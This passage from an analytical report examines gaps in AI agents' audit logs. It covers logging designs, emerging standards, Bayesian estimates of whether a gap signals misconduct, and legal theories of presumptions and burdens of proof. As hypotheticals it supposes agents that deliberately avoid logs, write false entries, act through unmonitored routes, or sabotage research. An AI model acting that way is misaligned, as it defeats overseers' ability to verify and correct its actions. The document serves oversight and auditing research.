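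For comparison, Shaw changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Across five runs, crashes then lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each run. Every hash chain still passed verification. In Shaw's example, an agent gets permission to refund $450 and pays it, and the database then loses the record of that permission. An auditor would find an unexplained refund and no sign in the log that a record was missing.

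The strict design also records permissions for actions that may never have happened. The database contained 287 decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548, or 3.6% of all decisions, arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. An overseer who read the database as a list of actions could blame an agent for something it never did, so overseers still need a record of effects, such as the gateway's.

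Shaw ran everything on one laptop, did not test power cuts, and assumed that the operator was honest and that every action went through the checking service. An internet draft that Shaw cites states that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

### Designs that make gaps visible

The simplest way to expose a loss is to number the entries. If the log goes from 16 to 18, entry 17 is missing. Overseers also need someone outside the system to keep a record of the latest number, because a log that has lost entries 19 and 20 still looks complete.

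Recording when each action starts and ends helps auditors identify interrupted actions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes software that writes an entry before each action and another if the action fails. Nian and colleagues note that without such markers, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an approval step never happened or happened but wasn't recorded.

Another approach is to let only one component change the system's shared state. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a supervising agent that accepts or declines every change and writes exactly one log entry for each decision, including its reason for declining. Such a log would have preserved the rejected tool calls that SWE-agent's harness discarded.

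Lawful deletions need a record too. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, combines numbered entries with an independent custodian and "redaction receipts", which document that someone removed content. A receipt that gives the date, the rule and the person responsible would let an overseer tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious one.

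These designs also change what an overseer can infer from a gap.

| Design | What a gap then suggests | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | The software numbered an entry that then failed to save or disappeared | Actions that never received a number, and losses from the end of the log |
| Start and end markers | A start without an end means that the action or the logging stopped partway | An action with neither marker |
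| Deletion receipts | A missing entry with no receipt did not go through the normal deletion process | A false reason on a receipt |
| Gap markers | The action ran while the checking service was unavailable | An action that bypassed the service |
| Refusal without a record | The action took another route, or storage lost a saved entry | An action that bypassed the service and left no trace elsewhere |

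The last row provides the best factual basis for a presumption against the agent. If the firm's system reliably blocks any email that lacks a saved record, and the gateway shows an email without one, a dropped log entry becomes a much less likely explanation. Possible causes still include the agent, a person using its account and a fault in the checking service, so even this gap would not establish disloyalty.

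### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Some evidence can survive in an agent's output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts a model's choice of words according to a secret key, leaving a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

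This method might show that the agent wrote the summary attached to the fourth email. It would not show who sent the email or whether anyone approved it, and the method works only if the operator turned it on beforehand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot check compliance or repair an altered log.

### Cost, privacy and retention

Saving each record before answering limits how fast agents can work. Shaw's prototype could give one customer a median of 58.5 decisions per second across five test runs, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Individual runs ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions per second. Another prototype that Shaw cites handled 27,193 requests per second when it kept records in memory, but about 242 when it saved each one to disk. An agent that emails legal summaries will never approach these limits, but a company running thousands of agents might.

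Stopping an agent may do more harm than slowing it down, because in fail-closed mode a database failure halts every action that needs a decision, including urgent ones. Shaw describes Tracekit, a system that lets operators choose whether to fail closed for each class of tool. The firm could block the agent from sending attachments without a record but let it keep reading files and leave gap markers. That seems a sensible compromise, since a presumption of fault matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

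Independent records also take up space. Dai and colleagues' outside log had to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it actually held 2.78 times as much because two programs rewrote their whole file at every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the links between an action and the information behind it as the part that takes the most resources to record and search. An overseer also needs those links when several companies each hold part of the evidence.

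The same work suggests protecting privacy by encrypting selected fields, restricting access to particular purposes and setting how long records are kept. Zhao would keep only what the verdict requires in the independent record. For the firm's policy, the gateway could store the recipient, time, sending program and attachment fingerprint, but not the document. The fingerprint can later confirm that a particular file was the one sent, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. This works less well for a rule against disclosing a client's identity, because checking compliance requires the text itself. Nian and colleagues acknowledge they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

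Operators should also keep matching records for the same length of time. If the firm deletes its approval log after three months and its gateway log after a year, every properly approved email will eventually look like State D. The firm could safely keep small records of recipients and fingerprints for longer than the documents, so that clients could complain late without the firm having to store every attachment indefinitely.

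### Where the technical standards stand

Two formal standards on AI logging were close to completion in autumn 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and a model for recording events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management process. Zhao cites an ISO record that places it at the final-draft stage (code 50.20) from 28 August 2026.

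Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it to national members for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) links both the European draft and the ISO/IEC standard to the logging article of the EU's AI Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to identify which events to log, what deployers should monitor and what the instructions for use must contain. It also refers to the ISO/IEC standard.

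The agent-identity draft, AIMS, is at a much earlier stage. According to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*, it began in March 2026 as a proposal from engineers at several companies, and by September an IETF working group had adopted it and issued version 00. It is still unfinished and creates no legal duty. Other proposals to the IETF are individual drafts. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained log format and, as Shaw notes, requires a record before any high-risk action. Another draft describes an architecture for linking a user's intent to the delegation, approval and execution that follow.

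These documents could eventually provide a specification that makes a presumption easier to justify. Zhao did not have access to the text of the two formal standards, but found that the other guidance does not identify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao proposes adding details such as an email's recipient to the minimum fields in AIMS, and having each operator name a second writer for every kind of consequential action. Under the current AIMS draft, an operator could meet the minimum logging requirements and still be unable to show who sent the fourth email.

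## How often would a missing record lead to a false accusation?

When the record that would settle a dispute is missing, an overseer who presumes misconduct will sometimes accuse an agent that behaved properly. How often a missing record leads to a false accusation depends on how common misconduct is, how often records are missing after misconduct, and how often they are missing after proper conduct. If misconduct is rare and the logging is unreliable, nearly all the accusations will be false.

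### The probability of misconduct given a gap

Call each task that an agent carries out from start to finish a *run*. Let *r* be the share of runs that involve misconduct, *g* the share of those runs that have a gap, and *b* the share of sound runs that have one. Runs with both misconduct and a gap then make up *r* × *g* of all runs, and sound runs with a gap make up (1 − *r*) × *b*. The probability *p* that a run with a gap involved misconduct is:

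*p* = *rg* ÷ (*rg* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose misconduct occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and leaves a gap in the log 60% of the time, while 2% of runs without misconduct also have gaps. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 involve misconduct, and 60 of those have gaps. Of the other 99,900 runs, 1,998 have gaps. An overseer who presumed misconduct in all 2,058 runs with gaps would be right 60 times, or about 2.9% of the time. The overseer would also miss the 40 runs with misconduct but no gaps.

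A run with a gap has about a 97% chance of being sound. The 2% figure does not measure that chance, though it is easy to misread it that way. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to detect students who copy from AI assistants, makes the same distinction between a test's error rates and the probability that a flagged student copied. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how common copying is, and the study tries both 1% and 5%.

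The gap in the example is still fairly strong evidence. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, the Harvard law professor Kaplow (2013) measures the strength of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often harmful acts produce the evidence divided by how often benign acts do. Evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases is strong if it appears in 1 in 1,000 benign cases, because the ratio is 10. Evidence that appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases points towards innocence if it appears in 4 in 5 benign cases, because the ratio is then 1/4.

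The ratio for the gap is *g* ÷ *b*, or 30. Multiplying the odds of misconduct before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 999 become 30 to 999, or about 1 to 33. Misconduct is now about 29 times more probable, but it is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with.

Overseers who have far more information than a gap in the records face the same problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked people to review full records of research projects, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. The reviewers could use AI tools and rerun the experiments. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and reviewers performed as they did in the study, only about 1.6% of the reviews that rated sabotage at least 50% likely would be of sabotaged projects. Reviewers were told not to count gaps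 between logged sessions as sabotage, because these were known logging failures.

### How better logging makes a gap informative

Suppose the firm improves its logging so that only 0.01% of sound runs have gaps. In 100,000 runs, about 10 gaps are now innocent and 60 still come from misconduct, so the probability that a gap comes from misconduct is 86%. The agent's behavior hasn't changed. A gap has become informative because the firm has removed nearly all the innocent causes.

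The table varies the inputs. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Runs with misconduct | Misconduct that leaves a gap | Sound runs with a gap | Probability of misconduct given a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.01% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
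| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Nobody knows these rates for working agents, but the formula sets a limit. Even if misconduct always leaves a gap, a gap makes misconduct more likely than not only if misconduct is at least about as common as innocent gaps. An operator can estimate the rate of innocent gaps by testing its logging software. If that rate is 2%, the operator would have to believe that roughly 1 run in 50 involves misconduct before it could presume misconduct from a gap on the balance of probabilities.

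The last row of the table describes an agent that never leaves a gap when it misbehaves, perhaps because it writes a false entry or uses a route that no other system monitors. Every run with a gap is then free of misconduct, so a presumption against gaps would produce 1,998 false accusations in 100,000 runs and no true ones. The logs of all 100 runs with misconduct would look complete. Fewer innocent gaps would mean fewer false accusations, but would not help catch this agent.

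An independent record, such as the mail gateway's, could reveal it. Good independent records therefore raise *g* and also help the operator explain innocent gaps.

The probability of disloyalty is lower still, because some misconduct is careless. If a tenth of the 60 runs with both misconduct and a gap involved disloyalty, a run with a gap would have a 0.3% probability of disloyalty.

### Repeated gaps

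A second gap in the same run seems to strengthen the case against the agent. If the two gaps had unrelated causes, the overseer could multiply their likelihood ratios (30 × 30), and the probability of misconduct would rise from 2.9% to 47%. A third such gap would raise it to 96%.

But gaps often share a cause. Theodoro found that two logs lost many of the same actions when one fault interrupted both. Suppose a fault that has caused one gap in a sound run has a 50% chance of causing another, while a misbehaving agent that has left one gap has a 60% chance of leaving a second. The second gap then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability of misbehavior from 2.9% to 3.5%.

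Counting gaps over many runs has a different problem, because busy agents accumulate innocent gaps. If 2% of sound runs have a gap, an agent that completes 100 sound runs has an 87% chance of at least one gap and a 32% chance of three or more. A rule that suspended agents after three gaps would therefore suspend about a third of blameless agents by their hundredth run.

The overseer could require more gaps before acting. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of systems that flag suspicious people, finds that false positives fall very quickly once the required number of flags exceeds the number expected by chance. The system also starts to miss real targets once the requirement exceeds the number of flags they typically produce. A rule requiring eight gaps in 100 runs would suspend only about 1 blameless agent in 1,000, but it would rarely catch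 an agent that misbehaved in just two of those runs.

### Long and difficult runs

Longer runs are more likely to have gaps in their logs by accident. Suppose the software has a 0.1% chance of losing the entry for each action. A run without misconduct then has a 2% chance of a gap if it has 20 actions, and a 39% chance if it has 500. Even if misconduct occurred in 1% of the 500-action runs and always left a gap, only 2.5% of the runs with gaps would involve misconduct.

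Gaps also cluster at busy times because, as Shaw observes, records are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress. In the checking service Shaw tested, each worker process handles at most 64 requests at once and refuses any more without recording anything. If the agent's software let actions go ahead without the service's answer, a busy hour could leave many gap markers that had nothing to do with the agent's conduct.

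Misconduct may be more common in difficult runs too, since an agent that keeps meeting errors and refused permissions has more occasions to try a workaround. This can make gaps look more suspicious than they are. Suppose half of a firm's runs are short and half are long, misconduct occurs in 0.1% of the short runs and 1% of the long ones, and gaps are no more common with misconduct than without it among runs of the same length. If the firm analyzed all its runs together, it would still find gaps about 1.7 times as often in runs with misconduct as in runs without it, because long runs have more of both.

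An overseer should compare a run with sound runs of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise the agents with the hardest work will receive most of the false accusations.

### When is the probability high enough to act?

Let F be the cost of penalising a sound agent and M the cost of missing misconduct. If the overseer penalises the agent, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If the overseer does nothing, it is *p* × M. Penalising is the cheaper choice when *p*M > (1 − *p*)F, which rearranges to:

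*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

In the first example, M must be more than about 33 times F, because for every run with misconduct and a gap there are about 33 sound runs with gaps. With the improved logging, M only has to be more than about a sixth of F.

The legal standards of proof fit the same formula. The balance of probabilities is the right threshold if the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 75% makes sense if penalising a sound agent is three times as bad as missing misconduct, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, cites a survey in which American federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75% on average.

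Kaplow argues that a single probability threshold for all decisions would be absurd in medicine. A vaccine may be worthwhile for someone with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the disease, because the vaccine costs little and the disease is serious. A dangerous experimental treatment may be unwise even for a patient who has a 90% chance of dying without it, if it offers little benefit and might kill someone who would have survived.

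The probability of misconduct needed to justify a response to a gap can therefore depend on the response. Suppose, again for illustration, that catching misconduct saves the firm $5,000. A review costs $50 whatever it finds, so it is worthwhile if the probability of misconduct is above 1%. Suspending a sound agent costs $1,000, so suspension is worthwhile only above about 17%. At 2.9%, the firm should review the run and leave the agent working. Reviewing all 2,058 runs with gaps would cost about $103,000 and save up to $300,000. Suspending the agent each time would save the same amount, but the mistaken suspensions would cost nearly $2 million.

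The review is worth its cost only if it can find something. A reviewer may settle the matter in minutes if the gateway or another system recorded the missing action. When no such record exists, as with the approval log that Zhao's firm lost, reviewing the run will probably save nothing, and the money would be better spent on finding out why the log failed.

### Who is hurt by a false finding?

The operator bears much of F. It loses the agent's work during a suspension, and it may lose clients if the finding becomes public. Clients can suffer too, for example if a legal summary arrives after a deadline. After a finding of disloyalty, other operators who use the same model might also restrict it.

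Penalising a sound agent on a false finding harms the overseer and can leave the real problem in place. If faulty software dropped the entry for the fourth email, blaming the agent won't stop the software from dropping others. If an employee sent the email from the agent's account, that employee still has access to the account.

Liability for mistakes can also discourage useful work. Kaplow gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice claims, and operators might similarly keep agents away from long tasks. The law professors Allen and Stein argue in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that convicting innocent people weakens everyone's reason to obey the law, because obedience offers less protection. A firm that penalised every gap in the records would penalise only 2% of sound runs in the first example, so good conduct would still be worthwhile.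 In the runs of 500 actions, it would penalise 39% of sound runs, and good conduct would protect the operator much less.

### Does a presumption have to be probable?

Supporters of a presumption can accept this arithmetic and reply that their rule decides who bears a loss, not how probable misconduct was. Some legal presumptions follow what usually happens, such as the presumption that a properly conducted marriage is valid, which Crummey (2025) mentions in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*. But courts also give defendants the benefit of the doubt without believing that most claims against them are false. Allen (2025), writing mainly about criminal cases, says that virtually all evidentiary devices manipulate the burden of persuasion. Moving that burden changes which side suffers from the court's mistakes.

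Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* provides the most developed economic argument for separating liability from probability. Kaplow argues that if the purpose of liability is to influence people before they act, the strength of evidence required should balance the harm prevented against the benefits lost. Requiring slightly weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages, or "chills", more benign ones.

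The share of defendants who are guilty does not directly enter this calculation, so the best threshold could correspond to "any ex post probability whatsoever" that a particular defendant did wrong. By this reasoning, a presumption that is right only 2.9% of the time could be worthwhile if it prevented very serious harm and discouraged little useful work. One that is right 86% of the time could be a mistake if the harm were trivial and operators gave up valuable uses of agents to avoid liability.

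Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. When an authority decides whether to license a driver or approve a drug, it needs to know how common the harmful type is and how much harm each error would do. An examiner should demand more assurance before licensing someone to transport hazardous materials than before issuing an ordinary licence. Deciding whether an agent keeps access to its mailbox is similar, so the operator needs to know the probability of misconduct and the values of F and M. Kaplow regards taking away a licence for drunk driving as a mixed case, because it deters drivers beforehand and keeps a dangerous one off the road afterwards. A regulator that suspended a firm's agent would also serve both purposes.

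Allen and Stein reject Kaplow's approach to liability. They argue that no court could gather the information this approach requires, because even a simple category such as trespass includes both walking across a field and dumping toxic waste. They add that people would change their behaviour to exploit each new threshold, so courts would have to keep revising it. In their view, the laws of negligence, contract and crime already reflect a balance of harms and benefits, so courts can concentrate on the facts.

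They also accuse Kaplow of neglecting base rates. In their example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test wrongly identifies 1% of healthy people as ill, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. The example is a good warning about gaps in records, but a weaker objection to Kaplow, who also says that doctors must consider base rates when choosing a treatment. Their real disagreement with him is about liability for past conduct.

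The objection about information is harder to answer. Kaplow replies that the ordinary civil standard, taken literally, needs nearly as much information. Allen and Stein respond that in most cases courts compare the parties' accounts and choose the one that is more coherent and fits the evidence better, without calculating probabilities. This theory is known as *relative plausibility*. In *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, Nance (2019) considers the theory important but incomplete, and especially weak as a model of the burden of proof.

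*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) keeps the probabilities but replaces the fixed 50% threshold with a ratio between them. According to Allen and Stein, Cheng would have a court compare specific accounts, so a defendant could not add the probabilities of two defences.

Comparing explanations one at a time could be unfair to an agent because a gap can have many innocent causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the agent deliberately avoided the log when it sent the fourth email, a 30% chance that the log dropped the entry, and a 30% chance that a person used the account. Deliberate avoidance is the most probable single explanation, but there is a 60% chance that the cause was innocent. An overseer should add up the probabilities of the innocent explanations, as Bayes' rule does by including every innocent gap in *b*.

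The argument that a presumption only allocates risk works best when a loss has already happened and somebody must bear it. If a client's contract requires the firm to pay for any email it cannot show was approved, the firm can pay without anyone concluding that the agent misbehaved. Zhao notes that a verdict about a policy does not by itself decide liability, so an auditor could still report the email as undecidable. Probability still affects how much the rule costs, since in the first example the firm would pay for about 33 sound runs for every one with misconduct.

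The argument fails once someone treats the presumption as information about the agent. A developer who retrained a model on 2,058 presumed violations would be correcting sound conduct in 1,998 of them. An operator who retired the agent as disloyal would make the same mistake. Even a rule that only makes operators pay needs a reason for putting the loss on them, and the usual reason is that they will then keep better records.

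## Would operators keep better records under the threat of presumed fault?

A presumption of fault would give honest operators a reason to keep better records, because they could use those records to defend themselves. It would do less to stop an operator from deleting a log that proves serious misconduct, since losing under the presumption can still be less damaging than producing the log. Economists have modelled both effects, but there is little evidence from practice. The closest comparison is police body cameras, and most research on those covers rules about switching cameras on, not presumptions about missing footage.

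### When silence counts as an admission

Two economists showed in 1981 that people with good news will reveal it if others treat silence as bad news. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. Milgrom studied a similar salesman in *Good News and Bad News*. In both models, buyers who hear nothing about quality assume it is the lowest possible.

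Suppose ten operators each have a complete log for the year, and each log shows a different number of violations, from 0 to 9. A client can read any log that an operator offers but cannot demand one. At first, the client expects an operator who offers nothing to have the average number of violations, 4.5. Operators with 0 to 4 violations therefore do better by showing their logs. The average among the rest is now 7, so the operators with 5 and 6 show theirs. The average rises to 8, so the operator with 7 does the same, and then the one with 8. Only the operator with 9 violations gains nothing by disclosing, and the client can work out that number anyway. Economists call this *unravelling*.

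Unravelling needs no legal presumption, because the client's reasoning pressures operators to show their logs. But it works only if the client knows that every operator has a log, operators can hide a log but not falsify it, and showing a log has no downside for the operator. The last condition fails if a log contains other clients' secrets.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone has something to disclose. In Dye's 1985 model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Investors cannot tell them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they judge silence less harshly, which makes it easier for managers with bad news to stay silent.

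Suppose showing a log would cost an operator between $0 and $100 in compensation, with every amount equally likely. Innocent faults destroy a share *q* of the logs before anyone reads them. A client who sees no log claims the average cost of all the missing logs, whether lost or hidden, and the operator pays it. Operators will therefore hide any log that would cost them more than this charge, which settles at 100 ÷ (1 + √*q*) dollars.

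| Logs lost innocently | Charge for a missing log | Operators with a log who hide it | Missing logs that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | None | None |
| 1% | $91 | 9% | 10% |
| 4% | $83 | 17% | 20% |
| 25% | $67 | 33% | 50% |

Even if only 1% of operators lose their logs innocently, one operator in eleven can hide a bad log. Those who lost their logs innocently pay $91, although their logs would have cost them only $50 on average.

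Presuming the worst about every missing log would restore full disclosure, because no operator would gain by hiding a log if a missing one always cost $100. But operators who lost logs innocently would pay twice what they would have paid on average had the logs survived. They could avoid this by proving that the loss was innocent, which makes deletion receipts and gap markers valuable. Cutting the rate of innocent losses from 25% to 1% would also reduce hiding by almost three-quarters, without any change in the law.

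### Does the burden of proof affect how careful people are?

The disclosure models start with an existing log, but operators also decide how carefully to run their agents and how much to record. Economic models of the burden of proof are mostly about care, but their results also have implications for record-keeping.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, found that moving the burden need not change how careful anyone is. They assume that both sides have the same evidence, know what it contains, can present it cheaply, and must present all of it or none. The party with the burden then presents the evidence if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. Careless defendants therefore lose and careful ones win, whoever has the burden. As long as the law requires only precautions that are worth their cost, defendants will take them under either rule.

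This is known as the *neutrality result*. Hay and Spier make no claim about how far it holds in practice. Its main assumption fails in the dispute over the fourth email, because neither the client nor the firm has evidence that would settle the question.

Even under neutrality, the burden of proof affects the cost of lawsuits. Hay and Spier would place it on the plaintiff if the probability of fault times the plaintiff's cost of proving it is less than the probability of no fault times the defendant's cost of proving that. By this rule, in the earlier example, where 2.9% of runs with gaps involved misconduct, the burden should move to the operator only if proof would cost the client more than about 33 times what it would cost the operator. That could happen if the client had to search thousands of files and the operator knew which one mattered.

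Hay and Spier also explain how a court can draw an inference when neither party presents evidence. Suppose both parties have a reliable video of an accident, and everyone expects the defendant to lose if nobody plays it. An innocent defendant would play it, so a defendant who does not is probably at fault. If everyone instead expects the plaintiff to lose without the video, its absence suggests innocence. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the burden of proof determines which one people hold. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007), by Demougin and Fluet, similarly treats the burden as a way to coordinate expectations, but with imperfect evidence that the parties may distort.

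Guerra and colleagues found that neutrality fails once people cannot always prove the truth. In their model, an operator can either take a precaution that costs *C* or do without it. The chance of an accident is *P*₀ without the precaution and *P*₁ with it, and an accident causes a loss of *L*. The operator takes the precaution if:

- under the ordinary rule, *C* < (1 − *a*) × *P*₀*L*, where *a* is the chance that the victim cannot prove carelessness
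- under a presumption of negligence, *C* + *P*₁(*fL* + *E*) < *P*₀*L*, where *f* is the chance that a careful operator cannot prove its care and *E* is the cost of presenting evidence

Suppose a $300 precaution cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss from 10% to 2%. It saves $800 on average, so the operator should take it. But if clients fail to prove carelessness 80% of the time, a careless operator expects to pay only $200 and will not spend the $300. Suppose instead that negligence is presumed, and that a careful operator spends $500 on evidence after an accident and still fails to prove its care 30% of the time. The precaution is then worthwhile for the operator, because the expected cost is $370 with it, including the $300, and $1,000 without it.

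As proof becomes harder, the ordinary rule begins to resemble no liability, while the presumption begins to resemble *strict liability*, under which the operator pays for every accident regardless of care. Strict liability still encourages care, because careful operators have fewer accidents, but it gives them no reason to keep better records, since no record would change the outcome. A presumption meant to improve logs must therefore be one that a good log can rebut.

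The calculation above assumes that a careless operator can never fake its proof. Guerra and colleagues warn that the presumption could discourage precaution if false evidence succeeds more often than true evidence fails. If careless operators could win 80% of the time with false records, carelessness would cost them $250 on average, including the cost of the evidence. Being careful would cost $370, so operators would stop taking the precaution.

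Some early evidence suggests that presumptions of fault encourage recording. Guerra and colleagues cite studies by Frezza and Parisi (2021) and by Parisi and others (2022), in which presumptions of negligence in some European countries led drivers and firms to install dashboard cameras. But almost all European insurers also offer lower premiums for video recording, so the presumption may not be the only cause. Guerra and colleagues consider the presumption's effect on care an unsettled empirical question.

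### Who should bear the burden?

*Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2015), an earlier version of their work, proposed placing the burden of proof on the "best discovery-bearer". This is the party who can invest most effectively in evidence technology, whose precautions are least affected by courts' mistakes, and who does not already bear the losses that remain when nobody is at fault.

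Compared with a client, an operator meets most of this description. Unlike the client, it can install a second logging system. Under ordinary negligence law, the client also bears the loss when the operator has been careful. It is unknown whether operators' precautions respond less to mistaken verdicts than clients' precautions do.

Economists disagree about whether the burden of proof should fall on the person whose behaviour the law wants to change. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) concludes that placing it on the other party gives the strongest incentive. Existing law usually does this. For example, an accident victim has to prove the defendant's negligence, while the defendant has to prove any negligence by the victim. By this reasoning, a client should have to prove the operator's fault, and presuming fault from gaps in the records would weaken the incentive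 it was meant to strengthen. The disagreement with Guerra and colleagues matters most where both sides can obtain some evidence, because a client who bears the burden has little to present if the operator controls the only log.

### Shirking and speculative lawsuits

A presumption also changes who sues. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, modelled an employer who hires a worker, cannot see how hard the worker tries, and may sue if the project goes badly. Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, set out the details of the model. The worker earns a fixed wage, so only the threat of a lawsuit encourages effort, and a project can fail even if the worker tried hard. In court, each side spends money on evidence, and the employer's chance of winning is:

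employer's evidence ÷ (employer's evidence + *w* × worker's evidence)

The weight *w* represents the presumption. If both sides present the same amount of evidence, the employer wins half the time when *w* is 1, a quarter of the time when it is 3, and three-quarters of the time when it is 1/3.

A strong presumption in the worker's favour stops all lawsuits, and workers shirk. A strong presumption in the employer's favour reduces shirking but brings lawsuits. Between these extremes, some workers shirk and some employers sue. According to Bernardo and colleagues, the best presumption depends on how much effort matters, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily a diligent worker can mount a defence than a lazy one.

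Records are relevant to that last factor. Bernardo and Talley assume that shirkers pay more for favourable evidence, because they have to search harder for it, coach witnesses or bribe them. When the employer presents evidence first in their model, a moderately strong presumption can lead diligent workers to defend themselves while shirkers give up. If the presumption is too strong, the diligent workers give up as well. An operator facing a presumption that strong would save money by keeping no log and paying every claim.

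Some of the lawsuits would have no merit. In *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay gives an argument for always putting the burden on defendants that holds only if plaintiffs know whether their claims are good and every case goes to trial. Under those conditions nobody would bring a bad claim, so making plaintiffs prove good ones would waste money. If the parties can settle, however, an operator who would have to spend $5,000 to rebut a presumption might pay a client $3,000 to drop a baseless claim, and the client may sue in the hope of getting it. Clients who learn of a gap in a log are also likely to be unsure whether their claims are good, since the gap hides what happened.

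### When destroying the log still pays

Suppose an agent's log proves that it sent confidential files to strangers, and that producing the log would cost the operator 100 in damages and lost business. Without a presumption of fault, clients can occasionally prove the case in other ways, so destroying the log would reduce the operator's average cost to 20, a saving of 80.

Now suppose a court presumes fault from the gap and the operator rebuts the presumption 30% of the time, perhaps with testimony that the agent usually works well. A gap then costs the operator an average of 70% of 100, or 70, so destroying the log still saves 30.

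The presumption does give operators a reason to keep less damaging logs. If it raises the cost of a gap from 20 to 70, an operator would keep a log that would cost it 50, which it would otherwise destroy. It would still gain by destroying logs that would cost it more than 70, which record the worst conduct. An operator whose log shows no fault also has more reason to keep it, because the log now saves it up to 70 instead of 20.

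To protect the worst logs, overseers would need an independent record, a separate penalty for destruction, or both. If the independent record always revealed the missing entries, an operator would gain nothing by destroying the log. If it revealed them only some of the time, the operator could still gain unless it also risked a penalty. Let *d* be the chance that the independent record reveals both the destruction and the missing entries, and let *S* be the penalty. An operator that destroys the log pays 100 + *S* if the record exposes it and 70 on average if not, so destroying the log costs more than keeping it when *S* is greater than 30(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*. Without the presumption of fault, the 30 in this formula becomes 80.

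| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed with the presumption | Penalty needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 720 |
| 50% | 30 | 80 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 |

The presumption therefore makes the necessary penalty much smaller, but better independent records reduce it further. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty to a ninth of its size.

A court could instead make the presumption more severe. If an operator who failed to rebut it had to pay 150, a gap would cost 105 on average, so destroying a log to save 100 would lose money. But an operator who lost a log through an innocent fault, and could rebut the presumption only half the time, would pay 75 on average. A penalty for deliberate destruction would not fall on that operator, although someone would have to prove intent, as Rule 37(e) already requires for its most severe measures.

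Overseers could also fine operators for poor records without presuming anything about the agent's conduct. This fits Zhao's advice to report a lost approval log as a record-keeping failure, and it avoids false accusations of disloyalty. However, a small fine would not stop an operator from deleting a damning log. With a fine of 10 and no presumption, an operator would pay 30 for a gap and still save 70.

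### Police body cameras

Like operators, police officers with body cameras control a record that others may use against them, and many have failed to make it. *Missing Police Body Camera Videos* (Fan, 2017) describes a Denver trial in which cameras recorded only 21 of 80 uses of force. Some of the officers involved did not have to wear cameras, but even among patrol officers who did, the cameras captured just 47% of 45 incidents. In an early Phoenix trial, officers recorded 6.5% of traffic stops and 47.5% of domestic violence incidents, although policy required them to record. More than half of the big-city policies that Fan collected specified no consequence for failing to record.

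The *Incident recordings* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires officers to record when they answer a call or approach someone to enforce the law, with exceptions such as undercover work. If an officer fails to switch on a camera or tampers with it, a judge, jury or investigator may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. This inference does not apply in a criminal case against the officer. If the prosecution tries to use the officer to introduce statements or conduct that the officer should have recorded, the court also presumes that evidence inadmissible unless the prosecution rebuts the presumption.

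Neither rule applies if the camera malfunctioned without the officer's knowledge and the agency's documents show that the officer checked it at the start of the shift. This exception rewards an easy precaution. A similar rule for agents could excuse a gap in the records if the operator had tested its logging software that day and kept the result.

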